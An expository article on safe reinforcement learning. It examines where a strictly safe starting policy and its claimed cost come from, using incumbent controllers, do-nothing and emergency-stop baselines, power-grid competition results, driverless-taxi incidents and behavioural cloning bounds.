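# Where a strictly safe starting policy comes from, and what fails when it is wrong

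## What a strictly safe starting policy is and how learning algorithms use it

In safe reinforcement learning, a strictly safe starting policy is a way of choosing actions that is given to a learning program before it has any experience and is assured to stay under a safety limit with room to spare. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trying actions and recording the results. Some of these trials go badly, which hardly matters in a board game. But a self-driving car should not cross the middle of the road while it learns to drive, and a program that tunes a cellular network has to stay within its power limits from the first day. Researchers have designed algorithms that respect such a limit throughout learning, provided that someone supplies the starting policy. They usually include only a sentence or two in their papers about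 where that policy would come from.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation at every step. The learner runs its policy in episodes of H steps, and the environment resets after each episode. Each step gives a reward, which the learner tries to maximise, and a cost between 0 and 1, which represents harm, risk or the use of a scarce resource. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so totals can differ greatly between episodes under the same policy. A policy's expected cost is its long-run average total cost per episode. The threshold τ is the largest expected cost that the safety constraint allows.

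The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, build it from eight ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the episode length H, the transition probabilities, a reward function, a cost function, the threshold τ and the distribution of the first state. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend on the present state, action and step, and on nothing earlier. The learner knows the states, the actions, H, τ and how episodes begin. It has to estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from what it observes. The expected cost of a policy π is then

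C(π) = E[ c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ],

where the s and a are the states and actions that come up when π runs. A policy is safe if C(π) ≤ τ and strictly safe if C(π) < τ. The difference τ − C(π) is its slack, or margin.

The example used from here on has episodes of H = 10 steps, so an episode costs between 0 and 10, and the threshold is τ = 2. The learner receives a starting policy and a number b = 1, the policy's claimed cost per episode. A person supplies b, so it may differ from the true cost c₀, which depends on the environment. The claimed margin is d = τ − b = 1. If the policy really costs 0.7, its true slack is τ − c₀ = 1.3. The largest slack that any policy in the environment attains is called the Slater margin, written ρ. If some policy costs nothing, ρ = 2.

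The learner could stay safe by running the starting policy forever, but it would lose reward. Regret measures this loss as the expected reward of the best safe policy minus that of the policy the learner ran, summed over all episodes. If the best safe policy has an expected reward of 6 per episode and the starting policy has 4, a learner that never departs from the starting policy has a regret of 2K after K episodes. Regret that keeps growing in proportion to K shows that the learner has stopped improving. Designers therefore want both safety and sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

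### What zero violation promises

Let π₁, π₂, …, π_K be the policies that the learner runs in its K episodes. The zero-violation guarantee of Liu and colleagues is

Pr( C(π_k) ≤ τ for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small failure probability that the operator picks, say 0.05. It covers all the episodes jointly. With probability at least 95 per cent, the whole run of learning contains no policy whose expected cost exceeds the threshold. This is a good deal stronger than what earlier algorithms for unknown CMDPs achieved. Several of those in the comparison by Liu and colleagues let the total violation grow with the square root of K.

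That formula involves two kinds of chance. The failure probability δ covers the chance that the learner's data give a false picture of the environment. The randomness of individual episodes is averaged out in the expected cost C(π). The guarantee therefore limits expected cost but not the cost of any one episode. For example, a policy that costs 0 in four episodes out of five and 10 in the fifth has an expected cost of 2. That equals the threshold in the running example, so the policy is safe by definition, even though one episode in five costs five times the threshold.

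A cap on every single episode requires a different constraint. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) remark that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash, so they do not let a safe policy in one episode offset an unsafe one in another. Their constraint still averages over the randomness within an episode, as Liu and colleagues' does.

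### Why the learner cannot do without prior knowledge

Suppose that at the first step of each episode the learner enters either a left or a right corridor and cannot turn back. In environment A, the left corridor has no cost and the right one has a cost of 1 at each of the ten steps. In environment B, the costs are reversed. Before the first episode the learner has no data to tell A from B, so it must choose the same way in both. Let p be the probability that it goes left. Its expected cost is 10(1 − p) in A and 10p in B. Staying within τ = 2 requires p ≥ 0.8 in A and p ≤ 0.2 in B, so no value of p works for both environments.

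Choosing p at random does not restore the guarantee. The two acceptable ranges do not overlap, so in at least one of the environments p falls outside the acceptable range with probability at least one half, but the operator asked for at most δ. Each environment does have a policy with a cost of zero, which makes the Slater margin 2, the largest possible value, but the learner cannot identify that policy without trying one.

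A starting policy solves this problem by ruling out some environments. If the learner is told that going left costs at most 1, environment B is no longer possible. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) states the general requirement that the learner begin with a set of actions that is safe under every constraint function it still considers possible. Without such a set, learning without violations is impossible. The paper's algorithm therefore starts by discarding every candidate constraint function under which the initial actions would be unsafe. The starting policy thus serves as information about the environment, and the safety of the first episodes depends entirely on whether that information is true.

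*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about regret for a learner that repeatedly faces a branching sequence of decisions, as in a card game. In general, any algorithm that meets the threshold in every round with high probability has linear regret. Sublinear regret becomes possible if the learner already knows a strategy that strictly satisfies the constraint.

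In the slides for their talk, Bernasconi and colleagues distinguish a known strategy that lies exactly on the threshold from a strictly safe one, which lies inside it, and only the strictly safe one permits sublinear regret. In the running example, a starting policy with a cost of exactly 2 uses up the whole allowance, so even a small chance of running an untested policy that might cost 10 raises the worst case above 2. A starting policy with a cost of 1 leaves an allowance of 1, which the learner can use to try untested policies.

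How much the learner must know varies from paper to paper. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), which deals with repeated choices among a fixed set of options, calls the first rounds the most critical and assumes that the learner knows the strategy with the largest slack and its exact costs. Stradi and colleagues assume that the learner knows some strictly safe policy and its exact expected costs. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require only an upper bound on the costs. So do Liu and colleagues in the appendix to their paper, where the safety proof needs only c₀ ≤ b < τ. This weaker assumption is the one that matters in practice, because an engineer can sometimes justify a bound but can hardly ever justify an exact figure. "Claimed cost" here means such a bound.

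### Run the starting policy until the estimates are good enough

OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, runs only the starting policy until the data show that policy to be safe by a comfortable margin. After that, it chooses among all the policies that the data show to be safe.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm records how often it has visited each combination of state, action and step, the average cost and reward it saw there, and which states came next. It puts an error range of width √(Z/N) around each average, where N is the number of visits and Z grows logarithmically with the size of the problem and with 1/δ, so a hundred times as many visits make the range ten times narrower.

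The algorithm uses the counts to make two biased estimates, one of cost and one of reward. To stay safe, it overestimates cost by adding (1 + H|S|) times the width of the error range to the average observed cost, where |S| is the number of states. The 1 allows for error in the cost itself. The H|S| allows for error in the transitions, because each of the |S| next-state probabilities may be off by one width, and a wrong prediction of the next state can change the total cost by at most H. The algorithm also overestimates reward, adding a bonus wherever it has little data, which makes unfamiliar actions more attractive.

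The learner then computes the pessimistic cost of the starting policy and compares it with (τ + b)/2, the midpoint between the threshold and the claimed cost, which is 1.5 in the running example. If the pessimistic cost is 1.5 or more, the learner runs the starting policy for another episode and counts again. Once the pessimistic cost drops below 1.5, the learner considers all policies with a pessimistic cost of at most τ = 2 and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. It finds this policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

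Switching at the midpoint leaves the learner other policies to choose from, because the starting policy's pessimistic cost is then at least 0.5 below the threshold of 2. Suppose an unfamiliar policy has a pessimistic cost of 10. A blend that follows it with probability 1/17 and the starting policy otherwise has a pessimistic cost of at most 10/17 + 1.5 × 16/17 = 2, so the blend qualifies. If the unfamiliar policy's true cost is below 10, its pessimistic cost falls as the learner gathers data about it, and blends can follow it with higher probability and still qualify.

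The safety proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the true costs and transition probabilities lie within their error ranges throughout learning. When they do, no policy's true cost exceeds its pessimistic cost, so every policy the learner picks after the switch costs at most τ. Before the switch, the learner runs only the starting policy, which costs at most b by assumption. This part of the proof doesn't use the data. Early on, the starting policy's pessimistic cost can be far above τ, and the learner still runs it because of that assumption.

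That early period can be very long. Suppose the formula is applied to a problem with two states, two actions, ten million planned episodes and δ = 0.05. Suppose also, as the most favourable case, that the starting policy passes through the same states with the same actions each time, and that its observed costs average 1 per episode. After one episode its pessimistic cost is above 1,000, although no episode can cost more than 10. It falls below 1.5 after about 4.6 million episodes. Sharper statistics would shorten the wait, but the calculation suggests how heavily a worst-case guarantee can depend on the starting policy, even in a toy problem with a generous margin. A later section covers how the wait and the regret grow as the margin shrinks.

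The same gate can serve aims other than reward. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022), the learner explores without a reward, to learn the environment well enough for any later task. It also keeps to the starting policy until that policy's estimated cost plus an allowance for uncertainty is low enough. After that, it picks the policy whose results it can predict least well from those that pass the safety test. Because the learner then replaces some of that policy's actions with random ones, the test reserves part of the threshold for the cost those actions may add.

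### Mix the starting policy with an untested one

S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, tries new policies from the first episode and mixes them with the starting policy. Its setting differs slightly from that of OptPess-LP. The learner minimises losses, and an adversary may change the losses from one episode to the next. Costs still come from a fixed distribution, so the learner can estimate them.

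The algorithm begins each episode by choosing a candidate policy. It first uses the optimistic ends of its cost estimates to form the set of all policies that might satisfy the constraint. If the estimates hold, this set contains every safe policy and some unsafe ones. The algorithm then picks a policy from the set that does well on the losses seen so far. This candidate may well break the limit if the learner runs it alone.

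The algorithm then works out the worst that the candidate could cost. It takes the upper end of each cost estimate, multiplies it by the largest probability, among those compatible with the data, that the candidate comes to that state and action, and adds up the results. Zuo and Stradi, who restate the rule in compact form, write w for this pessimistic cost and cap it at the length of the episode, since ten steps can never cost more than 10. If w ≤ τ, the candidate runs. If w > τ, the algorithm runs the starting policy with probability

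λ = (w − τ) / (w − b)

and the candidate with probability 1 − λ. It draws the lot once, at the beginning, and follows the chosen policy through all H steps. Where there are several constraints it computes λ for each of those that the candidate might break and uses the largest.

At the outset the learner knows nothing about the candidate, and w = 10. Then λ = (10 − 2)/(10 − 1) = 8/9, so the candidate runs on average in one episode out of nine. If later data bring w down to 3, λ = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, and the candidate runs half the time. When w reaches 2, λ is 0 and the starting policy is no longer used. Since w cannot rise above 10, λ never needs to exceed 8/9 while the estimates hold, and this steady minimum of exploration lets Stradi and colleagues prove sublinear regret. In general, the candidate gets the largest share of episodes the margin allows, 1 − λ = (τ − b)/(w − b), which is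 the claimed margin divided by how much more the candidate might cost than the starting policy.

That the mixture is safe takes two lines to show. If the starting policy costs at most b and the candidate at most w, then

expected cost of the mixture ≤ λb + (1 − λ)w = w − λ(w − b)
= w − (w − τ) = τ.

With w = 10 the sum is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2, and with w = 3 it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2. The rule uses the whole allowance, and the equality holds only if b is right, so an error in b directly causes an error in the bound.

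In the one episode out of nine, the learner runs a policy it knows nothing about for all ten steps, and the episode may cost 10. The guarantee holds because the learner chose the policy at random before the episode, and the guarantee limits expected cost. A fixed timetable of eight episodes of the starting policy followed by one of the candidate has the same worst-case expected total over nine episodes, 8 × 1 + 10 = 18, or 2 per episode. But if the candidate does cost 10, the timetable breaks the zero-violation guarantee in every ninth episode, while the random choice never breaks it. Somebody watching the machine would find it hard to see the difference. Whether expected cost is the right thing to limit therefore depends on what a cost of 10 stands for. If it is a high electricity bill, averaging seems harmless. If it is a crash, the operator would have to set τ so low that even the average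 is tolerable.

The two rules also use the starting policy at different times. OptPess-LP relies entirely on it at first, but after the switch, its safety test compares pessimistic costs with τ and no longer uses b. S-OPS uses b in its formula whenever the candidate might break the limit, which could be in most episodes.

### Where the policy might come from

Both algorithms take the policy and its claimed cost as inputs, and neither has a step that produces them. The papers remark on where such a policy might come from more than they argue for it. Stradi and colleagues observe that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Huang and colleagues mention solutions that engineers have already deployed and verified, imitation of experts, and training that first brings the cost below the threshold and only later optimizes the reward.

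Such remarks reflect four views about where a safe starting policy comes from. The first is that a safe option already exists, either the system now in service or doing nothing. The second is that the learner can acquire a safe policy by copying people or controllers that have kept within the limit. The third is that engineers can compute one in advance from a prior model, such as a simulator or physical equations with error bounds. The fourth is that nobody should assume a safe policy is available at the start, and that the learner should search for one and accept a limited amount of violation on the way.

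## The view that a safe option already exists: incumbent systems and doing nothing

People rarely build a learning program for a job that nobody does yet. A cellular network, for example, already has settings before a learner starts tuning them, and someone or something has kept it within its power limits. Huang and colleagues base their case on this, noting that human experts already guide the running of cellular networks and that rule-based programs already drive cars safely. Such solutions may earn a modest reward, but they can still serve as the starting policy because improving the reward is the learner's job.

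Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, name one candidate for a safe starting policy, a cautious rule-based driving controller that puts avoiding collisions first and enforces strict speed limits. They also separate the assumption that a strictly safe policy exists from the assumption that the learner knows one and knows its costs. Only the second assumption protects the learner while it learns, as the example of the two corridors showed. To support the second assumption, they write that such a policy is "often available" in practice and cite Huang and colleagues, who base this on a general remark about engineering.

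In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) defend assuming a strictly safe starting policy only on the grounds that it is necessary, which gives no reason to expect that an operator will have one. They call the policy "inexpert", meaning it respects the constraint but visits too little of the environment to learn from. In their implementation, OptPess-LP kept choosing the starting policy for long stretches, so a mistake about an incumbent system's cost would matter for a long time.

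One advantage of incumbents is that they have already run in the real environment, with its potholes, faulty sensors and impatient drivers, so their record includes hazards that no engineer thought to put into a simulator. People may also have already accepted the harm an incumbent does, but that acceptance covers only the episodes in which the incumbent runs. If the incumbent's cost is 1 and the threshold τ is 2, the learner may run policies with twice the cost of today's system. An operator who promises that learning will make nothing worse has to set τ = 1, and then the incumbent leaves no allowance for trying anything else.

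### What an incumbent's record covers

An incumbent's record reflects the conditions it ran under. Suppose a driving controller has an average cost of 0.5 per episode on dry roads and 3 on wet ones. Its average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 over a year in which one episode in five is wet, and an engineer reports b = 1 in good faith. The operator then moves the cars to a city where three episodes in five are wet. The same controller now averages 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, which uses up the whole allowance.

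Electricity grids are going through a change of this kind. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), several of whom work for grid operators, write in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that engineers' traditional tools are becoming increasingly inadequate as networks take in more renewable energy. They organised a competition in which programs ran a simulated grid for a week at a time. In one part of it, at least one program coped with each test week in which renewables supplied 17 or 22 per cent of the energy. There were seven weeks that no program coped with, all at 27 or 32 per cent, although the contestants had trained on mixes of up to 30 per cent.

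A good record may also belong to more than the policy. Suppose a human supervisor steps in during one episode out of five and each time averts a cost of 6. The log shows an average cost of 1. Without the supervisor, the controller would cost 1 + 6/5 = 2.2 and break the limit. Huang and colleagues' example of an expert-guided network raises this difficulty, because the experts' judgement is part of what kept the network safe, and nobody can hand it to a learner as a table of action probabilities. (Training a program to imitate the experts is a separate proposal, which the next section takes up.)

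Some systems are designed from the start to work with a human operator. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes its grid program as a decision-support tool that leaves the final decision to a qualified operator. If the program ran for ten years without a blackout, that record would be partly due to the operator. A learner could still use the program and operator together as its starting policy, but the operator would then have to be on duty and paying attention in every episode that relies on that policy. Even an incumbent that worked alone, under the right conditions, has only a finite record, and a later section covers how long a record must be to support a given b.

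The record also covers only situations that the incumbent's own actions led to. OptPess-LP and S-OPS stay within that record because they never switch policies during an episode, but other algorithms do switch. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SOOPER, which keeps a cautious policy in reserve. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of future cost, and switches to the reserve policy when the sum reaches the cost limit. If the reserve policy is a driving controller that has never exceeded 50 km/h, its record doesn't show whether it can take over safely at 120 km/h.

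### When doing nothing is safe

A null action seems to avoid all this, since it needs no experts and no maintenance. The condition for its safety is easy to write down. Let N_h(s) be the expected cost from step h to the end of the episode if the system is in state s and the learner takes only the null action from then on. As a starting policy, which runs from the first step, doing nothing is strictly safe if N₁(s₁) < τ. As a fallback that the learner can use at any moment, it is safe if

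G + N_h(s) ≤ τ

for every step h, every state s that the learner can reach by then, and every cost G that it may have run up on the way. In words, the system must stay within its limits if everyone leaves it alone, wherever the learner has taken it.

A parked car that stays parked has a cost of 0, so N₁ = 0 and the margin is 2, the largest possible. With b = 0, the mixing rule gives λ = (10 − 2)/(10 − 0) = 0.8, so the learner could try a completely unknown policy in one episode out of five, compared with one in nine for the incumbent with a cost of 1. The best argument for null policies is that they tend to leave a large margin where they are safe at all.

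If the learner has already set off and is heading into a bend at step 4, doing nothing from then on takes the car off the road. This incurs a cost of 1 at each of the seven remaining steps, so N₄ is 7, far over the threshold. Doing nothing is therefore useless as a fallback in the middle of an episode, even though it was an excellent policy at the start.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make a similar distinction. A cleaning robot can usually stop without harm, they write, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Doing nothing from the first step does not always help either, because a program may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. They consider designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. An expert can sometimes write one by hand,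 but this takes time and is not always feasible. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns more generally of harm in any task that needs a sequence of actions and suffers if suddenly interrupted.

Even the meaning of "nothing" takes some deciding. Releasing a car's controls, holding them where they are and braking to a halt are different actions with different results, and N has no value until an engineer has picked one. (For a language model the nearest equivalent is a refusal, which a later section examines.)

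### An emergency stop that works everywhere

The condition on N disappears if one simply assumes a perfect stop. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do so openly in an algorithm called MASE. Their constraint is stricter than a limit on expected cost, since the cost of every single step has to stay under a limit with high probability. At each step MASE permits only the actions whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. When the learner arrives in a state where no action passes, it takes the emergency stop â, defined by

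P(s₁ | s, â) = 1 for every state s.

The stop returns the system to its initial state from anywhere, with certainty, and a new episode begins.

Each stop reduces the learner's reward by a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the actions in the state where it had to stop. Early in learning, the estimates are vague and many stops are false alarms, so the penalty is small. Once the estimates are precise, a stop means that the learner had got itself into a state with no safe action, and the penalty is large. MASE also revises the old penalties as its estimates improve. In tests on grid worlds and on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, it broke no constraint even during training. Both are simulations, in which a single command can return the learner to its starting point.

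Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural where safety is critical, because it is usually better to stay safe, even if that means calling in a human. They concede that human help can be too expensive in hazardous places, where the learner would have to learn how to return to the initial state by itself. They leave that problem to future work. Planetary exploration, one of their own motivating examples, is such a case. They mention that NASA's engineers want Mars rovers that stay safe with high probability, but nobody is on Mars to carry a rover back to where it started.

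Wendl and colleagues object that the assumption is restrictive, because such an action can in effect "stop time" at any state. For the car in the bend, it means assuming that N₄ = 0. The objection seems right for anything that moves or reacts chemically. The assumption is nearly true at low speed on a test track with a person at a real brake. The handover test in SOOPER suggests a way to do without the assumption. A learner could keep going only while G plus a pessimistic estimate of N stayed within τ, and it would then slow down before the bend. But it would need a model of the environment to predict what happens to an unattended car.

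### What happens to a power grid that nobody touches

Researchers have measured the consequences of doing nothing most thoroughly in Learning to Run a Power Network, the competition series that includes Marot and colleagues' contest. A program controls a simulated transmission network for a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. Demand and generation vary on their own. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and its current shifts to other lines, which may then overload. The run ends when some consumers lose power.

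The contest organisers set the result of a program that never acts as the zero point for scoring. An immediate blackout scores −100, and surviving the week scores 80, with up to 20 more points for saving on operating costs. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that this Do-Nothing Agent is still a frequent baseline in the field. The winning program at the 2020 contest averaged 59.26 points in the part where an opponent kept disconnecting lines and 51.06 in the part with changing energy mixes.

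Hassouna and colleagues report survival times, which are easier to interpret than scores. They ran each of the 2022 competition's 52 test scenarios with 20 random seeds. The do-nothing program had a median survival of 229 steps, about 19 hours. A greedy program lasted 1,014 steps, about three and a half days. Whenever a line passes 90 per cent of its capacity, this program simulates every available action and takes the one that relieves the network most. Their best program lasted 1,299 steps, about four and a half days.

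| Program | Median survival (of 2,016 steps) | Least possible expected cost in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 229 | 4.4 |
| Greedy rule | 1,014 | 2.5 |
| Best program of Hassouna and colleagues | 1,299 | 1.8 |

The last column translates these times into the running example by dividing the week into ten steps and assigning a cost of 1 to each step without power, with a proportional cost for part of a step. If the median is taken over all runs, at least half of the do-nothing runs cost 8.9 or more, so the average is at least 4.4, more than twice the threshold. The greedy rule, the closest thing here to an incumbent controller, also fails. Even the best program could have a slack of at most 0.2. The scenarios are deliberately hard and assume the energy mix expected for 2050, so the figures are weak evidence about today's grids. But they make it doubtful that either kind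 of ready-made policy will provide a safe start on the grids that people most want learners to help with.

Yet the successful programs do nothing most of the time. The leading teams of 2020 wrote rules to leave the network alone when no line was close to its limit. More than 70 per cent of the interventions by the top three programs consisted of a single change at one substation, followed by inaction. Hassouna and colleagues' program acts only when a line exceeds 90 per cent of capacity, except to restore the original layout when that is safe. So doing nothing may be a good choice at almost every step, even though a policy of never acting blacks out the grid within a day. This difference is easy to miss if the grid is observed only during quiet periods.

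### Pulling over and standing still

Driverless taxis need a fallback for situations their software cannot handle, and two obvious ones have gone wrong in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In a recall notice that November covering 950 cars, Cruise told the US road safety regulator that after some collisions the software might make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

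Staying put caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in the city and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its judgement first, and so many cars asked at once that they had to wait for answers.

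Blocking a junction is far less harmful than dragging a person, and two incidents cannot show how often either fallback fails. But they do show that the right fallback depends on the state, since a car with someone underneath it must not move and a car in the middle of a junction probably should. The power cut also revealed a harm that would hardly show in a single car's record. Traffic can flow around one stationary taxi, but dozens can close a street, so N for each car rises with the number of others doing nothing at the same time. The system also included remote staff, who could keep up on ordinary days, when requests came in a few at a time.

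### Inaction as a yardstick for side effects

A separate line of research gives doing nothing a formal role, and readers can easily take it for evidence that inaction is safe. Its aim is to stop a program from causing damage that its designers forgot to forbid, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

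r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In their version, d is the average loss in the program's ability to reach other states. To define the baseline, they assume a null action that has the same effect as switching the program off for one step.

The obvious baseline is the state that would have come about if the program had done nothing since the start. This goes wrong in a simple test. A vase is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a fall, and the program earns a reward for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure, and the program collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which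 compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the program a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂, … and penalises an action a in state s by

Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

where ∅ is the null action and Qᵢ is the most that the program could still achieve on goal Rᵢ after the given action. The full method with the stepwise baseline passed all five of their small grid-world tests, while the variant that measured from the start put the vase back.

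If a is the null action, the two terms in the formula are equal and the penalty is zero, in every state and for every set of goals. Doing nothing therefore counts as harmless by definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any point leads to a crash. The crash is then the baseline, so the program incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled anyway. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but add that it is hard to define one without reference to the task.

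In a later blog post, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Krakovna describes a worse case. A program has accelerated a car, which now keeps its speed unless the program intervenes. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. The program is penalised when it accelerates, because the method takes the future collision into account, but that penalty applies whether or not it brakes later. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one. A baseline measured from the start, in which the car never set off, does give the program a reason to stop.

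Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), however, write in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the baseline stands for what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". It is meant to filter out events that the program did not cause. Without such a filter, a program might take a person's lunch to keep the food available for future tasks. Any bad results of doing nothing are not side effects of the program's actions. Lindner and colleagues disagree about the purpose and hold that the baseline should be a safe policy.

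The reply is reasonable for measuring side effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also interprets the literature as using inaction as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a value against which to judge performance. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and keeps its designated baseline action. It adjusts the weight of the penalty during operation to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

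But the reply also means that the baseline can't be used as a starting policy. A safety constraint counts a pedestrian's death regardless of what the default was. Turner and colleagues' formula sets the penalty for doing nothing to zero, whereas the cost c₀ of doing nothing depends on the road and was 7 for the car in the bend. An engineer who took the null action from one of these methods as the starting policy and entered b = 0 would give the learner a false bound.

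*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also mentions a different reference value, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 for a learner that can pass any decision to a human. This value is the expected performance of a learner that always delegates. In a car, such a learner would do nothing itself, but the car would still get round a bend if the human driver was awake and knew how to drive.

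## The view that safe conduct can be learned from demonstrations

As the previous section noted, nobody can write down an expert's judgement as a table of action probabilities. A program that learns from demonstrations instead estimates that table from what the expert did. For example, it can learn to drive from recordings of skilled drivers.

People already do many dangerous jobs with few accidents, and they often find a task easier to perform than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of grasping an object with a robot, which is simple to demonstrate but can be hard to express as a reward function. Similarly, most drivers keep a sensible distance from the car in front, yet few could write down a penalty for every distance at every speed. Learning from recordings also requires no model of the environment, because the recordings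 come from real roads, and the learner can study them without driving.

### Why a clone is not the demonstrator

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded step as a question with a known answer. The question is the state, and the answer is the action that the demonstrator took. A standard prediction program then searches for the policy that best reproduces the recorded answers. (Pretrained language models imitate people in much the same way, and a later section returns to them.)

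The resulting policy, the clone, has an error rate ε. This is the probability, averaged over the H steps, that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator in a state that the demonstrator reaches. The last condition matters. After one wrong action the car may be halfway out of its lane, where the demonstrator never was, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound until the loss grows with the square of the episode length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for costs between 0 and 1 per step:

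C(clone) ≤ C(demonstrator) + εH².

In the running example with ε = 0.01, the chance that the clone makes at least one mistake in ten steps is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. An episode with a mistake costs at most 10, so mistakes add at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected cost. If the demonstrator's expected cost is 1, the clone's may be 2, which uses up all the slack even though the clone chooses correctly 99 times out of 100.

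The added cost can reach the full amount only if all the mistakes fall on the first step. If the clone is equally likely to err at every step, a first mistake at step h can affect only the steps from h onwards, and the total is at most 0.01 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.55. An engineer can use this smaller figure after confirming the error rate at each step on held-out recordings. Both figures limit only what the clone adds to the demonstrator's cost. Somebody still has to measure the demonstrator's cost itself, and a later section covers how.

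Ross and Bagnell's bound overestimates the extra cost when mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uHε, which is only 0.2 for u = 2. But ε must now be the error rate in the states that the clone reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, keeps this rate low by running the clone, asking the demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches, and training again on all the answers. They tested it on two video games, where crashes do no harm. On a real road, DAgger would let a clone drive before anyone had shown it to be safe, which is what a starting policy is meant to prevent. The demonstrator can take control part of the time, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

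### When errors compound less, and when they compound more

Foster and colleagues show that recordings alone can do better than the older analysis suggested. They train the clone to minimise the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded steps and so punishes the clone heavily for giving a recorded action a very low probability. If the demonstrator never acts at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's extra cost is at most

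8H · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded episodes and |Π| is the number of policies that the program can choose from. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,400/n in the running example, so 2,800 recordings would keep the extra cost below 0.5.

The proof counts the episodes in which the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once, whereas earlier proofs counted the individual steps where they disagreed. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the share of episodes with a disagreement is the same whichever one is in control, and recordings of the demonstrator are enough to estimate it. The older analysis used n recordings to bound the error rate per step, then multiplied by the episode length H to cover the whole episode. Foster and colleagues bound the share of episodes with a disagreement directly, which saves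 a factor of about H.

This result has conditions that human demonstrators may not meet. The demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates, and each candidate must use the same parameters at all steps. If each step has its own rule, the extra loss can again grow with the square of the episode's length. If the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the extra loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the episode, but the demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

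A human driver may react to a siren that the car's cameras cannot record, so no candidate policy matches the driver. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. Errors can also compound again in such cases. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the recordings contain enough information to avoid this compounding, but proves that any efficient algorithm can avoid only some of it.

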